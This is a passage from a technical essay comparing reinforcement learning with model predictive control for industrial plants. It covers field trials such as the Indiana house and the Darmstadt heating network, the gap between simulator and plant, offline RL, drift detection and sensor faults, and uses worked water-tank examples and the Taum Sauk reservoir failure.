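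| Small drone, air effects near the ground | 0.04 | Not needed | 4.07 | 4.59 |

RL beat MPC only on the uneven track, where all five training runs of the better RL algorithm did so. The reactor is the most relevant test for process plants. Although it is highly nonlinear and the MPC's model used the wrong reaction rates, RL's cost was still 1% higher than MPC's. The reactor responds slowly compared with the control interval, so the MPC has time to correct for its errors. Many industrial processes are similarly slow.

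*PC-Gym* reports more mixed results, also from simulation. Its MPC has perfect foresight, so the MPC's score is an upper limit rather than a fair comparison. On a normalized scale, the best RL algorithm scored 0.008 below that limit on a reactor and 0.002 below it on an extraction column, but 0.579 below it on a system of four connected water tanks. The RL algorithms ran with default settings, so better tuning might have narrowed the gap on the water tanks.

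Comparisons on real equipment are scarce. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of both methods in the same occupied house in Indiana. Each adjusted the thermostat setpoint of a heat pump for about a month, model predictive control (MPC) in winter 2023 and reinforcement learning (RL) in winter 2025. With outdoor temperature accounted for, the heat pump used 18.1% less energy under MPC and 20.9% less under RL than when the occupants chose the setpoint. The difference between the two methods is well within the statistical error. RL also kept the house colder, at an average of 18.3 °C against 19.1 °C, and the occupants reported discomfort three times. When the researchers removed the effect of the colder house, MPC saved 11.3% and RL 8.0%, though this difference was not significant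 either.

The RL controller in the house closely resembled MPC, because it planned with a simple physical model whose parameters it kept updating. One parameter drifted until the model implied that sunshine cooled the house. The researchers could spot the mistake because the parameter had a physical meaning. A similar error in an ordinary neural-network policy would be much harder to find.

Mulayim and colleagues also describe an earlier comparison in a commercial-building testbed, where a form of MPC cut energy use by over 50% and RL cut it by 48%. With either algorithm, the controllers often failed because of communication errors between programs.

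These results support the claim that a learned controller adds little where a good model exists. They are weaker evidence about whole plants, because the simulated tasks have a few variables and a distillation column can have hundreds.

### When learning wins

The case for RL is strongest when a process has no usable model. Bloor and colleagues describe work on bioprocesses, which vary from batch to batch. Researchers trained a policy on an approximate model and then let it adapt to the true process, and it outperformed a nonlinear MPC. However, Reiter and colleagues warn that some studies in which RL beat MPC with a poor model did not try robust control, which is designed for uncertain models. The uneven-track result is weak evidence for a similar reason, since an engineer could measure the friction and add it to the MPC's model.

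Strong nonlinearity gives RL an advantage mainly when it makes the optimization slow or unreliable. The reactor shows that nonlinearity alone isn't enough. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) reports that the optimal solution for some chemical processes typically cannot be computed in real time, and uses RL to adjust the recipes that operators already follow. Speed matters even more in drone racing, where researchers reported that RL beat MPC in flights with real drones. A water tank with a one-minute control interval meets none of these conditions.

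The screening test by Schulte and colleagues could make it faster to find the processes that do. It took about nine minutes on the reactor, compared with two and a half hours to tune and train the RL policy. But one step took more than two hours on a system with ten outputs, so the test isn't yet practical for a large plant.

### Learning inside a conventional controller

An owner can combine the two methods. In one hybrid, MPC solves thousands of example situations offline, a network learns to reproduce its answers, and the plant then runs only the network. The plant no longer has to wait for the optimizer, but it also loses the optimizer's explicit check of the limits.

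In another hybrid, the MPC still controls the plant and RL tunes it. In a numerical example from *MPC4RL* (2025), a software package for this purpose, the MPC drives a process to its lower limit, and disturbances push it below. After 30 training runs of 100 steps, the controller keeps a small margin and the violations stop. On the tank, an MPC that saves pumping costs might hold the level at exactly 0.2 m. If demand exceeds the forecast by 0.3 m³ per minute, the level falls to 0.17 m within a minute. RL would learn to plan for a minimum slightly above 0.23 m. An engineer could also set that margin by hand, but training can find the margins for many limits at once.

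An MPC is also a better starting point for learning than an untrained network because it gives reasonable control before any learning and typically has fewer parameters to adjust, as *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) points out. *GP--RL--MPC* (2026) adds a learned estimate of each state's long-term value to the MPC's objective. In a simulated reactor, the resulting controller tracked changing setpoints more closely than the plain MPC and had smaller persistent offsets.

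Learning can improve the simpler loops too. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also a simulation study, uses RL to find a combination of measurements worth holding constant, and an ordinary proportional-integral loop keeps it constant. Other researchers train a program on many simulated processes so that it can quickly tune a PID loop on a new one, which leaves the operator with a familiar controller.

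Hybrids weaken the case both for replacing MPC and for ignoring RL. If a vendor adds learned tuning to an MPC the plant already owns, the owner gets some of the benefit of RL for much less than the price of a new controller.

### What switching costs

The labour figures from the Indiana house are unusually detailed. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that setting up another house would take nine engineer-days for MPC and six for RL. Both totals include four days for sensors and connections, leaving five days of control work for MPC and two for RL. The estimates exclude upkeep. The RL system stopped five times because of faults in outside software or measurements, and each repair took half a day to two days. Maintaining the MPC took about ten days. The researchers put the cost of a day of engineering at more than $1,000, which is what a typical home would save over several years.

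Whether RL repays its engineering cost depends largely on the size of the energy bill. Suppose pumping water into the tank costs $15,000 a year, and RL saves 3% more than MPC, about the difference in the house before the correction for comfort. That is $450 a year, so six engineer-days at $1,000 each would take over 13 years to recover, before any upkeep. If an operator still ran the tank by hand and RL saved 20%, the same work would pay for itself in two years. At a chemical plant with a $15 million energy bill, a 3% saving is worth $450,000 a year, which would repay 500 engineer-days in just over 13 months. High engineering costs can therefore explain why small sites wait, but not why large plants that use a lot of energy do, unless their gain is close to zero or their other costs are much higher.

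One such cost is the simulator. Durkin and colleagues, several of whom work at Shell, say most processes lack a detailed dynamic simulator because one is typically too expensive to build and maintain. They propose training on historical data instead. Approval is another cost, though public figures for it are hard to find. Here the economic and safety explanations overlap, because the owner pays for the tests and reviews that make a controller acceptable. The same researchers attribute the rarity of RL in real plants to strict safety and stability requirements.

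### Whether it makes sense to wait

Advocates of learned control reply that the economic argument is about the wrong loops. Operators still run some loops by hand because conventional control failed there, as it had at Yokkaichi before ENEOS tried RL. In such a loop, the alternative to a learned controller is manual control, so the gain can be large.

A process too poorly understood for MPC is often too poorly understood to simulate as well. But a simulator can be too slow or too irregular for an MPC to optimize every minute and still be good enough to train a policy over several weeks. The case for learned controllers is strongest for loops with such simulators, and nobody seems to have counted these loops.

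Even where a learned controller would bring a real gain, the owner has a reason to wait, because they can learn from other companies' mistakes. Conventional control also keeps getting cheaper. Control Global notes that engineers can now set up model predictive control (MPC) inside some distributed control systems by simple configuration.

Liability, scarce skills and old equipment also slow adoption. In the Indiana house, the researchers worked through the thermostat partly because this did not void the heat pump's warranty. An owner who lets a learned program drive a compressor directly may lose that protection. Two doctoral students built the house's controllers, and for each it was a first real deployment. The MPC took about 190 working days, most of them spent on shared software and sensors. Plant engineers already know well-established methods for tuning PID controllers.

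Equipment that stays in service for decades limits what a new controller can access. The researchers could not access the heat pump's internal control logic, and the thermostat used its own sensor in a different place, so it often stopped the heating earlier than planned. A plant owner faces the same restriction with any packaged machine, and may have to wait until it is replaced before a learned controller can do more than write setpoints.

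## Distribution shift between simulator and plant, and over a plant's life

The controllers at Yokkaichi and Fadhili were trained on simulators before they ran real equipment. A plant never behaves quite like its simulator, and it keeps changing for as long as it operates. Both are forms of distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. Training a policy on the plant itself would avoid the first problem, but owners rarely allow it.

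### Learning by trial on a running plant

RL learns by trial and error, so many of its early actions are bad. If an untrained policy holds the tank's inlet fully open while demand is 0.6, the level rises by 0.14 m a minute and passes 1.8 m within six minutes. This does no harm in a simulator, but Durkin and colleagues consider it infeasible to run partly trained agents on production plants, for both safety and economic reasons.

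Real equipment also produces training data slowly. In the cooling tests that DeepMind and Google ran with Trane, the plant produced one sample every five minutes, or about 300 a day. At that rate, an algorithm that needed a million samples would have taken more than nine years to train, but the building managers expected the new controller to match the existing one within a few weeks.

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* describes how the Trane system did learn on running equipment, though. It retrained its networks every day on the data collected so far. The engineers set 59 limits on its actions, which it could guarantee by never sending a command outside them. Another 24 limits applied to measurements, such as temperatures and flow rates, that depend on how the plant responds. The system could keep within these only as well as its networks could predict,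 and the engineers accepted small violations, which a shopping centre can tolerate more easily than a chemical reactor can.

Other exceptions also involve systems that tolerate errors. Bloor and colleagues describe a policy for controlling the acidity of open photobioreactors. It first learned from a PID controller's records, then adjusted itself daily on the real process. In *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning*, Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on a real home energy system, with a safety layer correcting its actions. The system ended up costing the same to run as it did under simple rules.

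### Limits on average and limits at every step

Whether training is "safe" depends on what the limit means and when it applies. The usual form of constrained RL requires

E[ Σ c(h_t) ] ≤ κ

where c is a cost for breaking the limit, E is the average over many runs and κ is the allowance. On the tank, c could be 1 for every minute outside the safe set and κ one minute a day, which still leaves room for a rare but long overflow.

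A stricter form applies to each minute t separately:

P(0.2 ≤ h_t ≤ 1.8) ≥ 1 − δ

This still permits substantial violations unless δ is tiny, and it rules them out entirely only when δ = 0. With δ = 0.001, the tank may spend an average of 1.44 minutes a day outside the safe set.

The timing matters because a policy that is safe once trained may have overflowed the tank dozens of times while learning. Many algorithms multiply violations by a penalty weight and raise the weight whenever the average exceeds κ, so in effect they learn to respect the limit by first breaking it. According to Bloor and colleagues, process plants typically need strict limits during training too, but standard methods mostly address only the finished policy. Training therefore moves to a simulator or to old data.

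### Simulators and logged data

Training in a simulator keeps the policy's mistakes in software. Meta's *Simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) explains that the policy was trained offline because one that learned online might breach service requirements or let equipment overheat. But simulators differ from real plants, and the policy optimizes whatever the simulator rewards, including behavior rewarded only because of the simulator's errors. Researchers often don't measure the gap between simulation and reality. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026) points out that most reinforcement learning for connected devices, from building automation to railways, has only run in simulation.

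Offline RL learns from a log of past operation instead, and the errors it makes are of a different sort. Suppose operators have always kept the tank's inflow between 0.4 and 0.8. The algorithm fits a function Q(h, u), its estimate of all future reward if the controller sets inflow u at level h. It repeatedly moves each estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(h′, u′)

where r is the reward just received, h′ is the next level, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and the maximum runs over every possible next inflow u′. Some of those inflows never appear in the log, so the network has to guess their value. Say the true value of an inflow of 0.6 is −1 and that of 2.0 is −20, but the network guesses −0.5 for 2.0. The maximum selects that guess, and the policy opens the inlet wide. The mistake then spreads to the value of every level that leads there. An online learner would open the inlet once, watch the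 tank fill and correct the estimate. An offline learner has no way to check.

Algorithms limit the damage by favoring actions similar to those in the log. Conservative Q-learning lowers its value estimates for actions that the log does not contain. Implicit Q-learning never evaluates those actions. It penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates, for example nine times as heavily, so that its estimates reflect what the better logged actions achieved. With either method, the policy may be unable to learn much that the operators never tried. If they never filled the tank above 1.2 m before the morning peak, the log can't show whether doing so saves money.

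For reactor start-ups and changes between products, *HOFLON* (2025) searches for the action with the best estimated value but penalizes actions that look unlike the logged ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) reports that HOFLON outperformed both implicit Q-learning and the best historical runs on a polymerization start-up and a change of paper grade. The newer version estimates value with a Gaussian process instead of a neural network. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each estimate.

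A long log can still contain little information. If the tank's log came from the controller u = 1.6 − h, every reading of 0.9 m would come with an inflow of 0.7, so nobody could learn from the log what an inflow of 0.5 does at that level. The Trane engineers had this problem because the old controller followed fixed rules and repeated many of the same actions. A network could therefore predict energy use well while ignoring the actions. An ordinary accuracy score did not reveal this fault, but the engineers found it by testing whether the predicted energy use changed as it should when they moved a chiller's setpoint by half a degree Fahrenheit.

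The same lack of variety makes it hard to test a new policy on old data. The basic method gives each logged run a weight, the product over all its steps of

(probability that the new policy takes the logged action) / (probability that the old controller took it)

If the old controller always chose 0.6 at 1.0 m and the new one always chooses 0.7, the weight is zero and the run contributes nothing. Bloor and colleagues note that most industrial controllers are deterministic in this way. The method also assumes that the process has not changed since the log was made.

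Logged data has nevertheless been enough to train a working controller for at least one production data centre. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report 2,000 hours of experiments there, in which cooling used 14 to 21% less energy and stayed within the operating limits. This is good evidence that offline RL can work on live equipment, but 2,000 hours is under three months, which is too short to show much about the effects of ageing.

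### The Darmstadt heating network

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the Technical University of Darmstadt's ETA Research Factory that provides a rare direct comparison between a simulator and the plant it represents. The factory's high-temperature heating network has two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to make both heat and electricity, and a boiler that makes only heat. A storage tank holds heat for later use, so the combined units can run when electricity prices are favourable. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the producers and consumers of heat, and the controller cannot command it directly. The network must supply heat at 70 °C during production and 55 °C when it serves only the building.

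Every three minutes, the policy picks one of three options each for the two power units, the boiler and the storage tank, which gives 81 combinations. A power unit, for example, can be off or run at either of two temperature setpoints. Once a power unit starts, an added rule keeps it running for at least three hours. The policy replaces the supervisory rules in the PLC, but the PLC still operates the pumps, valves and temperature loops. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer leaves the permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production), the old rules take over until it returns.

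The researchers calibrated the simulator with plant data. Over a two-day check, its electricity total was within 6% of the measured value and its gas total within 5%. An earlier validation by Lademann, Clement and colleagues, in *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, had found simulated totals over 24 hours that were 13.3% too low for electricity and 11.6% too low for gas. The later calibration still left several parameters at the edge of their permitted ranges, which suggests that the model was missing something or that some measurements were wrong.

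| Measure | Rules, 90 simulated days | RL, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | RL, 3 real days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean runtime of the power units (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO2 emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
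| Total reward | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, RL cut the operating cost by 18%. On the real network, it cost about 4% more than the rules, and the temperature shortfall was three times as large. Only its emissions stayed slightly lower. Lademann and colleagues also report that RL did worse on wear in reality than in simulation, but their runtime figures suggest less wear, because the mean run grew from 4.4 to 10.8 hours and longer runs mean fewer starts.

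The policy behaved similarly in both settings. It kept the storage tank in constant use, switching often between charging and discharging, and never ran the second power unit. This steadied the temperature but did not exploit changes in the electricity price. The researchers give three likely reasons: the policy had no forecasts of prices or demand, the reward may have given too little weight to long-term cost, and the discount factor gave too little weight to future rewards.

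Those reasons explain why the policy ignored prices, but not why the same behaviour beat the conventional controller in simulation and lost to it on the plant. The researchers attribute that difference to the simulator, which was inaccurate despite its calibration. One possible cause is that the earlier validation compared the simulator with the plant only under the conventional controller. A simulator can match total gas use under that controller and still incorrectly model a storage tank that a new policy switches back and forth all day. The real tank holds layers of water at different temperatures, and three sensors cannot determine exactly how much heat is in it.

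Three days is also a short trial. The researchers could repeat the same heat demand for each controller but not the same starting temperatures, and a controller that starts with hot storage needs to produce less heat. Comparing costs per kilowatt-hour only partly corrects for this. The difference of 0.3 ct could therefore be due to the starting conditions, though the larger temperature shortfall is harder to explain that way. The rules' efficiency differed by five points between simulation and reality, about twice the difference between the two controllers in either setting. The trial therefore supports only the conclusion that an 18% saving in a calibrated simulator did not predict a saving on the plant.

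Controllers for simpler processes can transfer better from simulator to plant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) describes a policy that was trained on a simulator of one home and then ran the real heating with only limited departures from the comfort range. Sunshine overheated some rooms while their heating valves were fully closed, and a better heating policy could not have prevented this.

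### Change after commissioning

Even a perfect simulator would describe the plant only as it was when engineers built the simulator. Later changes can affect a policy in two ways. In an input shift, the process works as before, but the policy meets conditions that were rare or absent in training, such as a heatwave or an unusual peak in demand. In a process change, the same action under the same conditions leads to a different result, because a pump has worn or a catalyst has lost activity. A new feedstock is an input shift if the controller measures its composition, but otherwise looks like a process change.

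The Trane tests included several such changes. Dirt, scale and corrosion reduce a chiller's performance over months or years, and cleaning restores it at once, so cleaning can disrupt a learned model as much as the wear did. During the tests, the engineers also made several revisions to the program that passes commands to the equipment. Temperature readings drifted and then jumped when someone recalibrated the sensors. In cold weather, some plants can cool the water without running the chillers' compressors, which changes both the available actions and the limits on them.

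The tank shows how such changes combine. Its policy trained on demand between 0.4 and 0.8 and behaves near the target as u = 1.6 − h. Assume, generously, that the network follows this formula at lower levels too. If the inlet pump wears until it delivers only 70% of the commanded flow, the level settles where 0.7(1.6 − h) = d, which gives

h = 1.6 − d/0.7

| Pump | Demand (m³ per minute) | Level at which the tank settles (m) |
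|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.6 | 1.00 |
| Worn | 0.6 | 0.74 |
| Healthy | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Worn | 1.0 | 0.17 |

The worn pump is a process change and the high demand is an input shift. The tank stays in the safe set with either one alone, so an engineer who tested them separately would pass the policy. With both, the level ends below 0.2 m. Peak demand takes about 42 minutes to lower the level from 0.74 m to 0.2 m when the pump is worn, so the tank could run for months with short peaks before a long one drained it too far.

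A PI loop, which is a PID loop without the derivative term, would return the level to 1.0 m in all four cases. Even at a demand of 1.0, the worn pump needs a command of only 1.43, below the maximum of 2. This is a good reason to let a learned controller write setpoints and leave the pump to a conventional loop. It doesn't remove the problem, because conventional loops also ran underneath the policy at Darmstadt and could not correct its choice of heat source.

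### Training on varied simulators

Domain randomization prepares a policy for change by varying the simulator during training. Each run on the tank might use a different pump, delivering anywhere from 60 to 100% of its command, and a demand anywhere between 0 and 1. The policy can no longer do well by fitting one particular tank. It might learn a steeper response, such as

u = 0.6 + 3(1.0 − h)

With the worn pump and a demand of 1.0, the level under this policy settles at 0.72 m instead of 0.17 m. But the pump's output also fluctuates more, because a 1 cm error in the measured level now changes the inflow by 0.03 instead of 0.01. A policy trained this way may also perform slightly worse on a healthy tank than one trained only on healthy tanks.

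Randomization covers only the variations the designer thought to include. A policy trained on worn pumps has not necessarily learned to handle a leak. Training also cannot overcome a physical limit. If the pump delivers less than half its command, even the maximum command of 2 cannot meet a demand of 1.0. Bloor and colleagues cite work on bioprocesses in which randomization produced policies that worked under varying conditions. They also describe a network with memory that learned on many simulated processes and could adapt its tuning to a new one, though it might need additional data for processes far outside its training range.

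### Detecting drift

An owner can instead monitor the plant for signs that the policy no longer fits it. One kind of detector checks the inputs. On the tank, it would raise an alarm whenever demand left the range of 0.4 to 0.8. It would catch every unusual peak, but with a healthy pump those peaks are harmless, because the level stays at 0.60 m or above. It would miss the worn pump at a demand of 0.6, because that demand is within the normal range.

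A second kind of detector compares what the process does with what a model predicts. At 0.74 m the policy commands an inflow of 0.86. With a healthy pump and a demand of 0.6, the level should rise by 2.6 cm in the next minute, but with the worn pump it does not rise. The detector needs a meter on the outlet as well as the level gauge. Without one, a worn pump at a demand of 0.6 looks like a healthy pump at a demand of 0.86, because both hold the tank at 0.74 m with the same command.

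When predictions have random errors, reducing false alarms delays detection. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1 cm and are independent from one minute to the next. A detector that checks every minute and raises an alarm at errors above 3 cm would give about four false alarms a day, and most minutes it would still miss the worn pump. Averaging the errors over an hour reduces their standard deviation to 0.13 cm. An alarm threshold of four times that, about 0.5 cm, would produce a false alarm roughly once in two years and catch the worn pump easily. Real errors tend to persist from one minute to the next, so the true false-alarm rate would be higher.

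Hourly averaging works better for detecting gradual wear than sudden damage, because the alarm can come up to an hour late. If the pump lost 30% of its flow during a long peak, the level would fall from 0.60 m to below 0.2 m in 38 minutes. An ordinary low-level alarm would probably sound before the drift alarm, so drift detection cannot replace the plant's other layers of protection.

### Why retraining reopens approval

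An owner who knows that the plant has changed can retrain the policy. Lademann and colleagues at Darmstadt expect that changes such as new equipment or new energy prices may require adapting the simulator and retraining, generally with a new search for the algorithm's settings. The model in a model predictive controller (MPC) also goes out of date, but if a pump's flow has changed, an engineer can correct that value and leave the rest of the model alone. Retraining can change all of a network's weights, so the new policy may behave differently even in conditions unrelated to the pump.

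For this reason, tests of the old policy are only weak evidence about the new one. The retrained network may hold the tank at 1.0 m with the worn pump, but nobody yet knows what it does at 0.3 m, even if the old network behaved well there for years. Strictly, the owner has a new controller and should review it as one. If a plant retrained every year and each time repeated a six-month advisory period like Yokkaichi's, its learned controller would control the plant for only half the year. Reviewing only the changes would be quicker, but someone would have to show that the untested behaviour had stayed the same.

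The Trane system retrained daily, so its three-month tests used dozens of networks. The reported savings are therefore a result of the retraining procedure, not of any one network. An owner approving such a system would have to approve the procedure, together with fixed limits that hold whatever the latest network has learned. The 59 limits on actions could serve as those fixed limits, but the 24 limits on measurements could not, because whether the plant stays within them depends on the predictions of a network that is replaced every day.

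## Sensor noise, sensor faults and false readings

When the tank's pump wears, a PI loop can bring the level back to 1.0 m because the gauge still shows the true level. If the gauge is wrong, the loop holds the tank at the wrong level. A learned controller has the same weakness and may have a second, because a neural network's output can change sharply when its input changes slightly.

### Kinds of sensor error

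The table shows how each kind of error affects the tank when the policy u = 1.6 − h uses the gauge's reading in place of h.

| Kind of error | What the gauge reports | Effect on the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The true level plus a new error every minute | Level and inflow jitter around their proper values |
| Constant offset | Always 0.3 m too low | The level settles 0.3 m too high |
| Slow drift | A further 1 cm too low each month | An offset of 0.3 m after two and a half years |
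| Stuck reading | 1.0 m, whatever the level | The inflow stays at 0.6 |
| Delay | The level some minutes ago | Corrections come late, and the level may oscillate |
| Missing data | Nothing | Depends on what the software substitutes |
| Falsification | A value that somebody chose | Depends on what that person wants |

A stuck reading turns closed-loop into open-loop control. If demand falls to 0.4 while the gauge is stuck at 1.0 m, the level rises 2 cm a minute and reaches the top of the safe set after 40 minutes.

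A delay does more harm when the controller's gain is higher. Suppose the gain is 10, so that u = 0.6 + 10(1.0 − reading), and each reading is one minute old. After a 5 cm error, the level keeps swinging between 5 cm above the target and 5 cm below it, in a cycle that repeats every six minutes. With a gain of 1, the swings die out even when the readings are 15 minutes old.

A neural network needs a number for every input, so the software has to fill in missing data. If it substitutes zero, the policy responds as if the tank were empty and sets the inflow to 1.6. At a demand of 0.6, this raises the level from 1.0 to 1.8 m in eight minutes. If the software repeats the last value instead, the policy receives the same input as it would from a stuck sensor.

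Falsified readings need not look like a sensor fault. A broken gauge on a tank rarely gives plausible readings for long, but a person who knows how the tank behaves can make up readings that stay plausible.

Real sensor faults don't always fit a single category. During a restart at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, a tower's level transmitter showed 2.64 m and falling when the liquid had reached 30 m, according to the Institution of Chemical Engineers. The overfilling led to an explosion that killed 15 people.

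### Partial observability

A controller acts on sensor readings, not on the state itself. A process is partially observable when its current measurements do not fully determine its state. The tank would be partially observable even with a perfect level gauge, because the gauge does not measure demand or the condition of the pump. With an imperfect gauge, a reading of 1.0 m could correspond to a true level of 1.0 m or 1.3 m, and a policy that uses only the latest reading must respond to both the same way. A policy with memory can sometimes do better, for example by inferring demand from how the level responded to its last few commands.

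*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) uses a common formulation of the problem, in which the true state determines the reward but the policy chooses its action from an altered state. Like most related work, the paper assumes that every altered measurement is within a fixed amount ε of the true one. If ε is 0.02 m for the tank level, results under this assumption don't cover a gauge that reads 0.3 m low.

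### Why averaging removes noise but not an offset

Suppose the gauge's random error has a standard deviation of 0.02 m and is independent from one minute to the next. Let x be the level's distance from the target, n the error in the reading and K the gain. With demand at 0.6, the distance one minute later is

x′ = (1 − 0.1K)x − 0.1K·n

The first term shrinks the existing distance, and the second adds the effect of the new error. The two balance when

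standard deviation of the level = 0.02 · √(0.1K / (2 − 0.1K))

standard deviation of the inflow = 0.02 · K · √(2 / (2 − 0.1K))

With a gain of 1, the level varies by about 0.005 m and the inflow by 0.02 m³ per minute. A gain of 10 raises these figures to 0.02 m and 0.28 m³ per minute. At the higher gain, the controller adjusts the inflow to remove the whole apparent error every minute, so each error in the reading becomes an error in the level. The level is still far from the tank's limits, but the inflow varies by almost half its average, which would wear out the valve.

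If the gauge has no noise but reads 0.3 m low, the tank settles at 1.3 m while the operator's screen shows 1.0 m. The level stops changing when the inflow equals the demand of 0.6, and the controller sets that inflow only when the reading is 1.0 m. Changing the gain makes no difference, and an integral term would hold the tank at 1.3 m for every constant demand. If customers then stop drawing water and the policy still follows its formula, the level rises toward 1.9 m and leaves the safe set after about 17 minutes. With a correct gauge, it would have stopped at 1.6 m.

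Averaging nine readings cuts the random error to a third, about 0.007 m, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The offset is the same in all nine readings, so their average is also 0.3 m too low. Averaging also makes the controller slower to respond. If the inlet jams fully open with demand at 0.6, the true level is 1.70 m after five minutes, but the nine-minute average is only 1.23 m.

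Simulation studies often test controllers only against errors that averaging can remove. For example, *Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* includes a two-tank simulation with zero-mean noise, meant to represent realistic industrial conditions. Good control in that test is weak evidence that the controller would work with a gauge that consistently reads too high or too low.

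### The Taum Sauk reservoir

In the same month as the Buncefield explosion, a false level reading helped destroy a reservoir at the Taum Sauk hydroelectric plant in Missouri. The plant stored energy by pumping water up to this mountaintop reservoir, which had no spillway for excess water. A PLC, not a learned controller, stopped the pumps at fixed water levels, and operators could also stop them remotely.

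*Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an independent report for the federal energy regulator, traced the false reading to a 2004 renovation. The owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir and installed three sensors that measured the pressure of the water above them. To avoid piercing the new liner with bolts, the installers attached the sensors' protective pipes to cables fixed only at the top and bottom of the reservoir. The flow from the pumps pushed the pipes sideways and pulled the sensors upward, so they had less water above them and read low.

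The staff noticed some of this. In September 2005 they found the water only 10 cm below the top of the wall. One sensor read 30 cm higher than the other two, so they dropped it from the average and added 12 cm to the result. In October they saw that the pipes had moved, so they lowered the pumps' shutdown levels by 0.6 m.

That was not enough. On 13 December, a gauge in the pipe leading to the power station showed a level 1.3 m higher than the reservoir sensors did. That evening, the reservoir reading stayed flat for 12 minutes, although two pumps should have raised the water by about 0.6 m in that time. At 05:15 the next morning, an operator stopped the last pump just below the automatic shutdown level, but water was already flowing over the wall. Two backup probes should have stopped the pump earlier, but they worked only if both were wet for a minute, and the upper one was higher than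 33 sections of the wall.

The reservoir emptied in about 25 minutes. ENR's *Independent Panel Named to Investigate Missouri Reservoir Failure* reports that more than a billion gallons of water ran down the mountain, knocked a house off its foundation and injured three children. Hendron and colleagues also blame the lack of a spillway and the normal operating level, which was only 30 cm below the top of the wall and left no room for an error in the reading. A learned controller using the same three sensors would have received the same false level.

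### Why neural policies can overreact

The Lipschitz constant measures how sharply a policy can react to a change in its input. It is the smallest number L for which

|u(y₁) − u(y₂)| ≤ L · |y₁ − y₂|

holds for every pair of readings y₁ and y₂. If a reading is wrong by at most ε, the action is therefore wrong by at most L · ε. The tank's policy has an L of 1, so an error of 0.02 m changes the inflow by 0.02. If L were 50, the same error could change the inflow by as much as 1 m³ per minute, which is half the valve's range.

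Ordinary training does not limit a policy's Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. Each layer of a network can amplify a change, and *Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (2026) explains that multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound for the whole network. For example, three layers that can each amplify a change up to fourfold give a bound of 64. The true constant is often much lower because the layers rarely all amplify the same change. But if the simulator supplies perfect readings, a steep response to a few of them may not reduce the policy's reward, so training may leave it in place.

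*RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 RL methods under disturbances that included false observations, mainly on a simulated one-legged robot. Of the methods that learned by trial and error, the one that coped best with false observations had trained against an adversary and kept a memory of the last 100 steps, which can help it recognize a persistent error. Part of its advantage may come from longer training, since it trained for about 5 million steps and the ordinary version of the algorithm trained for 2 million. Most methods that learned from logged data did little better than the standard algorithms they were based on, which is a drawback for plants that have to train this way.

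The software for these tests can simulate a constant sensor offset, but none of the five observation tests in this comparison used one. Three added random noise, and two searched for the most harmful small error.

The size of a sensor error can be a poor guide to its effect. Chen and colleagues altered the camera images fed to a robot policy. The strongest blur cut the policy's performance to a third of normal, but a change in brightness that altered the images seven times as much had almost no effect.

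Learned controllers are not always more sensitive to sensor noise than conventional ones. In *Improving a Proportional Integral Controller with Reinforcement Learning on a Throttle Valve* (2024), two RL controllers had smaller errors than a PI controller at every noise level tested. The risk is that nobody knows how sensitive a network is until someone measures or bounds its sensitivity.

### Redundant sensors and voting

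A controller with two gauges can detect that they disagree but not which one is wrong. With a third gauge, it can use the middle reading. If the tank is at 1.3 m and the gauges read 1.00, 1.29 and 1.31 m, the middle reading is 1.29 m, while the faulty gauge pulls the average down to 1.20 m.

Like layers of protection, redundant gauges help only if they fail independently. At Taum Sauk, the sensors shared the same loose supports, so two of them could give matching but wrong readings. Gauges that work on different principles, such as a pressure sensor and a float, are less likely to fail for the same reason. The owner has to buy, calibrate and maintain all of them, so voting usually makes sense only for the most important measurements.

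Software can sometimes estimate a faulty sensor's value from the readings of healthy ones. But *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, notes that this also requires redundant sensors. A building may have several thermometers in connected rooms, but the tank has only one level gauge.

### State estimation and residual tests

State estimation combines the readings with a model of the process. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman published in 1960. Every minute, it predicts the level from the last estimate and the known flows, then moves the prediction part of the way toward the new reading:

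prediction = last estimate + 0.1(u − d)

new estimate = prediction + G · (reading − prediction)

G equals P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the reading's error, so it lies between 0 and 1. A noisy gauge makes R large and G small, so the estimate depends more on the model. Suppose the reading has its usual error of 0.02 m and uncertainty about the flows adds 0.005 m of error each minute. G then settles at 0.22, and the estimate's error has a standard deviation of about 0.009 m, less than half that of the raw reading. The estimate also avoids the lag of a plain average, provided the model and the flow measurements are right.

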